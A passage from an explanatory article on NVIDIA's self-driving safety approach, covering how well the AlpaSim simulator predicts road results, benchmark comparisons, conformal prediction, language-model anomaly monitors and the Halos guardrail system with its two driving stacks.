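A simulator tests only the scenes that someone puts into it. Pavone's crash reports are a useful source of scenes because they cover far more accidents than any test fleet will encounter. But they describe situations where human drivers crashed, and a learned model can fail where people rarely do. *LaWanle* (2026) found that leading driving models failed between 1.4 and 7.4 times as often per kilometre in turns as on straight roads. Testing only exotic events would miss many of these failures.

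Generated video also makes it easier to add unusual events. With OmniDreams, an engineer can insert a strange animal or an oversized object into the first image, and the model predicts how it moves from there. The engineer still has to think of what to insert, and the predicted motion may be wrong.

### How well simulated results predict road results

Luo and colleagues took 138 road drives through intersections and 75 along curvy roads, and reran each one in a simulator with the same driving software. The correlation between road and simulator was above 0.9 for both the distance to the nearest vehicle and how far the car strayed from the middle of its lane. The paper describes the simulator only as an internal one, but NVIDIA later identified it as AlpaSim.

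Their method uses the simulator without trusting it completely. It averages the results of many simulated drives and corrects that average by the gap between road and simulation in the paired drives. If simulated cars pass 30 centimetres closer to other vehicles than real ones do, the method adds the 30 centimetres back. With *n* paired drives, *k* further simulated ones and a correlation of *ρ*, the best version leaves this fraction of the original variance:

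1 − *ρ*² · *k*/(*k* + *n*).

For the distance to other vehicles at intersections, *n* was 138, *k* was 781 and *ρ* was 0.995. The variance fell by 82.9%, and a company would need an estimated 807 road drives to get the same precision without the simulator. The benefit disappears when simulated results don't closely track real ones. In a test with a four-legged robot, the correlation was 0.07, and the simulations were almost useless until the team trained another model to correct them.

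This is good evidence that AlpaSim can reproduce ordinary driving and help developers learn more from the same amount of road testing. The evidence is much weaker for crashes, because both measures are averages, and the paper states that rare failures need separate work. The test was also easy, since the simulator repeated drives that the same software had already completed on the same streets. A stronger test would be to predict where a new version will fail and then check the prediction on a road or test track.

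### One company's model, simulator and score

NVIDIA makes Alpamayo, AlpaSim and the AlpaSim Score, and uses them together. On 913 scenes, NVIDIA measured a score of 1.50 ± 0.13 for Alpamayo 2 Super and 1.37 ± 0.10 for a version of Alpamayo 1.5. The ranges overlap, so the newer model's lead is uncertain.

Outside tests suggest that Alpamayo has an advantage in AlpaSim. *LaWanle* gives results for Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim and in two simulators from other groups, HUGSIM and Odyssey. On sets of the same size, Gao and colleagues tested several other models, including WA-JEPA, a research model that had never trained in AlpaSim. Higher scores are better in all three simulators, but their scales differ.

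| Model | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.610 | 0.329 | 19.4 |
| WA-JEPA | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 |
| openpilot as shipped | 0.377 | 0.182 | 11.2 |
| openpilot after training by Gao and colleagues | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 |

Alpamayo 1.5 scores far above WA-JEPA in AlpaSim but well below it in HUGSIM and Odyssey. The most likely reason is that AlpaSim's scenes are familiar to Alpamayo, which was trained on NVIDIA's recordings, because AlpaSim also rebuilds its scenes from NVIDIA's recordings. Similarly, retraining openpilot in AlpaSim clearly helped it in other simulators, but its huge lead over WA-JEPA vanished in HUGSIM. Its Odyssey score is less informative because 68 of the 100 routes there share recordings with its training data. Gains in AlpaSim, including the 48.9% for Alpamayo 2 Edge, are therefore probably real but would probably be smaller in unfamiliar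 scenes.

NVIDIA has made such checks possible by publishing the simulator and many of its scenes. The challenge also uses private scenes that competitors can't see. NVIDIA runs it with the University of Hong Kong and KE:SAI, whose small model outscored Alpamayo. The organisers found several scoring errors in 2026. In some scenes, a car could break the rules by following the human's recorded path exactly. Another error caused cars to fail for leaving a route they were still on. The organisers fixed it in October and rescored all existing entries. A company that tested its own model in private could have missed such errors, or had less reason to look for ones that raised its score.

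The Washington panel discussed a plan for more independent testing. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation sponsored by the US government, had just announced a test platform with Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for self-driving vehicles. The platform would combine Mcity's test track with a digital twin of the track. Mark Rosekind, a former head of the US road safety agency, welcomed the prospect of an "independent, neutral setting", and Pavone said that simulation would have a key role. The platform could run the same test on the track and in the simulator, which would extend the comparison by Luo and colleagues to dangerous manoeuvres and to cars from any company. It would not be fully independent of NVIDIA, because it would use NVIDIA's software to simulate the sensors. By June 2025, according to Washabaugh, Mcity was also among the first users of Cosmos, NVIDIA's models for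 generating simulated video. This suggests continued cooperation with NVIDIA, but it doesn't show that the platform has tested any company's car.

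## Safety checks in the vehicle and evidence for release

In March 2025 NVIDIA launched Halos, its safety system for self-driving cars, which covers chips, software, testing and inspection. Pavone, who recommends end-to-end models, said in NVIDIA's announcement that Halos was particularly important for end-to-end systems because they "preclude traditional compositional design and verification". This means they can't be designed and checked one part at a time, as safety-critical software usually is.

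### Why end-to-end models are hard to verify

Compositional verification shows that a system is safe by showing that each part does its job and that the parts work together. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* describes the usual process. Engineers list the hazards, set a safety goal for each one, and grade each goal from A to D by how much it must reduce the risk. They turn the goals into requirements for the whole system, then for each piece of hardware and software. They test in the opposite order, starting with single pieces of code, then combinations of parts, then the complete car.

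Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h must be able to stop within 25 metres when a pedestrian steps into its lane. Engineers might allow 0.3 seconds for perception to detect the pedestrian, 0.1 seconds for the planner to command braking, and 0.1 seconds for the brakes to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s². The car covers 7 metres during these delays and 14 metres while braking, or 21 metres in total. If every part meets its requirement, the car meets the goal. If a new perception network takes 0.7 seconds, the total rises to 26 metres, and the engineers know which part to fix.

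An end-to-end model has no separate component for reporting pedestrians, and its internal numbers have no agreed meaning that a requirement could refer to. Engineers can still test the whole model, but passing a test is direct evidence only about similar scenes, and retraining the model to fix one failure may change how it drives in other scenes. Engineers can also inspect Alpamayo's written reasoning, but it influences the vehicle's path too little to serve as a specification.

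Modular stacks partly share this problem. NVIDIA's modular software runs more than 20 neural networks, according to the company's safety report, and nobody can specify exactly what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. A modular stack can also fail when every part works. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023), from Pavone's Stanford group, describes Tesla cars that reacted to switched-off traffic lights on the back of a truck and braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. The cars detected the lights and signs correctly but wrongly responded as if they controlled traffic.

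Both kinds of car therefore need checks while they drive. Pavone's 2023 talk *Building Trust in AI for Autonomous Vehicles* covered two methods for this, conformal prediction and monitors that use language models, along with traffic models for simulation.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a bound on its next one. Suppose a model predicts where a cyclist will be in two seconds. Engineers compare 99 of its predictions with what the cyclists did and sort the errors by size. If they accept a miss in 10% of cases, they use the 90th smallest error as the bound. If that error is 1.4 metres, the planner keeps the car at least 1.4 metres from the predicted position. With *n* errors and an allowed miss rate *α*, the bound is the error at position

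(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up,

counting from the smallest.

The rule works because the next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the 99 old ones, and in 90 of those places it is no larger than the bound. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the proof. The proof makes no assumption about how the model works inside, so the rule can be used even when nobody can specify those workings.

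The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. A bound calibrated in San Francisco may fail in Naples, where cyclists ride differently. The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases, as *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) explains. If 5% of encounters with cyclists happen at night, the bound could fail in all of them and still hold in 90% of encounters overall, as long as it held in about 95% of the daytime encounters.

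The method also does not solve the shortage of rare events. For a miss rate of one in a million, the formula needs 999,999 calibration errors. With fewer, the method returns every possible value, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes, which gives the planner no useful information.

In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021), Luo, Zhao, Pavone and colleagues applied conformal prediction to a system that warns drivers of danger. They calibrated it only on dangerous situations, so the guarantee limits the share of those situations in which the system gives no warning. Limiting that share to 5% takes as few as 20 examples, and in many of their setups fewer than 1% of safe situations triggered a false alarm.

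They acknowledge that the guarantee is less reassuring for a company with a large fleet than for a single driver. Most drivers will never have more than one collision, but a fleet will face many dangers, and the warnings could fail in many cars at once, for example when fog covers a city. The failures were not highly correlated in two real driving datasets, which is encouraging. However, a driverless car that missed 5% of dangers would not be safe enough for public roads.

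### Monitors for unusual scenes

A run-time monitor checks the driving system while it operates and triggers a safe response when something is wrong. Elhafsi and colleagues built one that detects scenes whose meaning is unusual, such as a truck carrying a traffic light. Twice a second, an object detector describes what the camera sees, and a language model reasons through the description to assess whether anything in it could cause the car to make a mistake.

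The team tested the system in the driving simulator CARLA, where it detected 46 of 50 anomalies. It also raised false alarms for 22% of ordinary observations, and for 46% in drives past normal traffic lights. At two checks a second, a 22% rate means a false alarm about every 2.3 seconds, so the car could not brake for each one. When the team gave the language model perfect descriptions, it detected all 50 anomalies and the false alarm rate fell to 8%, so most of the errors came from the object detector.

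In the same paper, the team also tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm controlled by a single learned model, and the result is less encouraging for end-to-end driving. The monitor mostly flagged the same distracting objects as a person would, but the arm failed about 30% of the time even with no distracting object present, often for no clear reason. The monitor can't predict such failures because it looks for confusing scenes, and these scenes look normal.

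In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues reduced the false alarms and dealt with the slowness of language models. Their fast check converts a scene description into numbers that represent its meaning and compares them with stored examples of ordinary operation. If no stored example is similar, a larger language model decides whether the robot needs to act. Until it decides, the robot keeps to a path from which it can still reach any of its fallback options, which usually means slowing down.

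On CARLA driving scenes, the best text-based version of the fast check detected 95% of anomalies with 5% false alarms, again with perfect object descriptions. The check took about a third of a second, while a full answer from GPT-4 took 19 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers about 260 metres in 19 seconds. The team tested the complete system on drones. In 500 simulated scenarios, which assumed that the language model would answer within 1.5 seconds, the drone always reached the fallback the model had chosen, compared with 23% for a planner that ignored the model's delay.

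A new city is difficult for the check because unfamiliar streets can look like anomalies. In one of their experiments, a version that compared camera images directly had a false alarm rate of 5% when its stored images included the test routes, and 57% when they came only from other routes.

In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) run the slow models before anything goes wrong. These models find possible stopping places and list general dangers, such as being near people, and conformal prediction sets the threshold at which a place counts as too dangerous. On synthetic descriptions of driving scenes, the best version averaged 90% accuracy across safe and unsafe cases. The hardware tests used a drone and a walking robot.

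Researchers outside Pavone's group have tried monitoring the car's actions as well as the scene around it. The monitor in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) first determines what a scene requires, then compares that with the car's motion. It was right on 83% of 235 computer-generated clips and caught 77% of the wrong actions. One variant, for which results are broken down by error type, caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are usually more dangerous. That variant took a median of 47 seconds per clip, so it is better suited to reviewing recordings than to stopping a car.

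Results also depend on the choice of language model. In one scene in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), three models estimated the chance of an anomaly at 5 to 10%, while a fourth estimated it at 90%. Pavone's group has shown that monitors can catch failures that conventional checks miss, but none of these studies tested a monitor in a real car. The false alarm rates suggest that a monitor should first prompt a closer look or a lower speed, not an emergency stop.

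### Halos and the two driving stacks

Halos includes what NVIDIA calls design-time, deployment-time and validation-time guardrails. The announcement doesn't specify exactly which measures belong to each stage, but the division is fairly clear. At design time, developers filter undesirable behaviour and biases out of the training data. At deployment time, checks run in the car, and NVIDIA combines modular components with the end-to-end model. At validation time, developers test the system in simulation and elsewhere. Pavone's group works on all three, according to its NVIDIA page, and its research covers uncertainty estimates, monitoring, models that account for traffic rules, and stress tests.

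Halos also comes with certificates. The German testing company TÜV SÜD certified NVIDIA's operating system for cars to grade D, the strictest level. This is useful evidence about the software a driving model runs on, but not about how safely the model itself drives.

The car's main guardrail is a conventional driving stack that runs beside the learned one. The public details come from Pavone's colleagues. Ali Kani of NVIDIA's automotive division explained the design to Ksenia Se of the newsletter Turing Post during a test ride in San Francisco. In his example, the end-to-end model detects a gap and plans a right turn at a red light where a sign forbids it, and the conventional stack blocks the turn. Matt Cragun, a product director at NVIDIA, described the arrangement differently at a Japanese conference in September 2026. He said each stack produces a path and an arbitration layer evaluates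 both and chooses one, according to Nikkei Business Special's *E2E Autonomous Driving Summit Seminar Review* (2026).

Vetoing a path is different from choosing between two, and neither account explains how the arbitration layer decides. In the earlier example of a ball rolling out from behind a van, the conventional planner finds a clear path and continues, while the learned model brakes in case a child follows. If the layer prefers the conventional path, the car loses the ability for which NVIDIA added the learned model. If it always prefers the more cautious path, the car also brakes for each stack's false alarms, and sudden braking can cause a crash.

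The two stacks can also make the same mistake. Suppose each misses a hazard once in 1,000 encounters. If the misses are independent, both stacks miss it once in a million encounters. But if one miss in ten has a cause that affects both, such as glare in a shared camera, both miss it about once in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

NVIDIA's safety report lists a search for such common causes as part of the company's design process. Its planned Level 4 hardware, Hyperion 10, has two main computers, 14 cameras, nine radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. This helps against glare or a failed chip, but extra sensors are less useful when both stacks misinterpret the scene. If both classify a stop sign on a billboard as real, the arbitration layer receives two paths that agree and has little basis for rejecting either. A monitor could catch the error, but only if it differed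 enough from both stacks not to make the same one.

### From demonstration to deployment

On Stanford Engineering's podcast, Pavone distinguished safety from availability, which is how much of the time a car can drive itself. He said engineers should maximise availability, but not at the expense of safety.

Moving to a new city increases availability in this sense. In 2019 Pavone expected companies to test in each city. His March 2025 episode of Everyday AI covered the difficulty of scaling up deployments and the use of data to handle local driving behaviour. Local data can probably teach a model how people drive in Madrid. But conformal bounds and anomaly checks also rely on past data, so engineers would have to recalibrate them there and show that they still work.

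In a safety case, a company explains why it considers its vehicle safe for a particular use in a particular place. For a driverless taxi in Madrid, it would have to define the streets and weather in which the taxi may drive, list the hazards, and explain why the remaining risk from each is acceptable. If one hazard is children hidden behind parked vans, the company might have to show that its simulated tests vary the scene enough, that test track results agree with the simulations, and that the arbitration layer doesn't discard the decision to brake. It would also need to show that the taxi can stop safely by itself when something fails.

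The evidence for release has to be about the model in the car. Pavone and Ivanovic wrote for NVIDIA in November 2026 that a key challenge in making a model smaller is preserving the quality of its reasoning and driving. Good results from the large Alpamayo model are therefore not enough to justify releasing the small one.

In October 2026 NVIDIA introduced Halos Safe, which links results from simulation, hardware tests, road trials and working fleets. NVIDIA developed the evaluation process with outside companies, including the testing firm TÜV Rheinland. Potter reports that regulators should be able to trace each piece of evidence to a specific test. This should make a safety case easier to check, but someone still has to judge whether NVIDIA chose the right tests and ran enough of them.

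Most of the European projects that use NVIDIA's system still needed regulatory approval at that point. Zurvas (2026) reports in *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines* that Mercedes-Benz had a driver-assistance system for city streets and was working with NVIDIA towards Level 4 limousines. The ride-hailing company Bolt wants at least 25,000 Level 4 cars from Lucid, but its first step is to collect data in Madrid in 2027, if regulators allow it. The Mercedes that Se rode in was a Level 2 car, so the driver was still the final safety check. Se notes that NVIDIA's code repository describes Alpamayo as an incomplete driving stack without redundant safety mechanisms or validation to automotive standards.

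### Criticism from both sides

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is a prominent critic of the industry's safety claims. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016), he and Michael Wagner warned that systems that learn from examples are hard to fit into the standard verification process. Pavone said much the same about end-to-end systems nine years later. As one remedy, Koopman and Wagner suggested pairing the complex driving function with a simpler safety function that checks it.

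Kani's version of NVIDIA's design is close to this, because a rule against turning on red is simple enough to verify. Cragun's version is further from it, because engineers would also have to verify that the arbitration layer chooses well between two complex drivers.

Koopman also argues in his book *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) that being safer than human drivers on average is not enough, for example if the cars shift risk onto pedestrians. This is a serious problem for conformal prediction, because its basic guarantee holds only on average. Engineers can calibrate separately for pedestrians, night driving and other cases, as Luo and colleagues did for dangerous situations, but each group then needs enough data.

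Some developers rely more on the learned model. The Japanese company Turing uses a single model from camera images to path and control, which avoids arbitration between two stacks, and it has shown drives in Tokyo without human intervention, according to Nikkei Business Special. But Turing presented the system as driver assistance for city streets, where a person can still take over, so the drives don't show that a learned model can operate at Level 4 without other checks. NVIDIA's approach is more common. A PwC consultant said at the same conference that most developers now combine an end-to-end model with rules for safety.

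Neither Koopman nor Se addresses Pavone directly. Koopman's arguments are about the industry in general, and Se's open questions, such as how much of a safety case can rest on learned parts, are about NVIDIA's system and its field. The best reply on Pavone's behalf is that he has acknowledged the verification problem and doesn't ask anyone to trust the learned model alone. His approach uses several imperfect checks, and his papers report many of the checks' weaknesses.

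That is a good defence of the research, but several checks make a car much safer only if they fail for different reasons. NVIDIA could support the claim that its checks do so by publishing how often the arbitration layer overrides each stack, how often those overrides are right, and how often both stacks fail at once.
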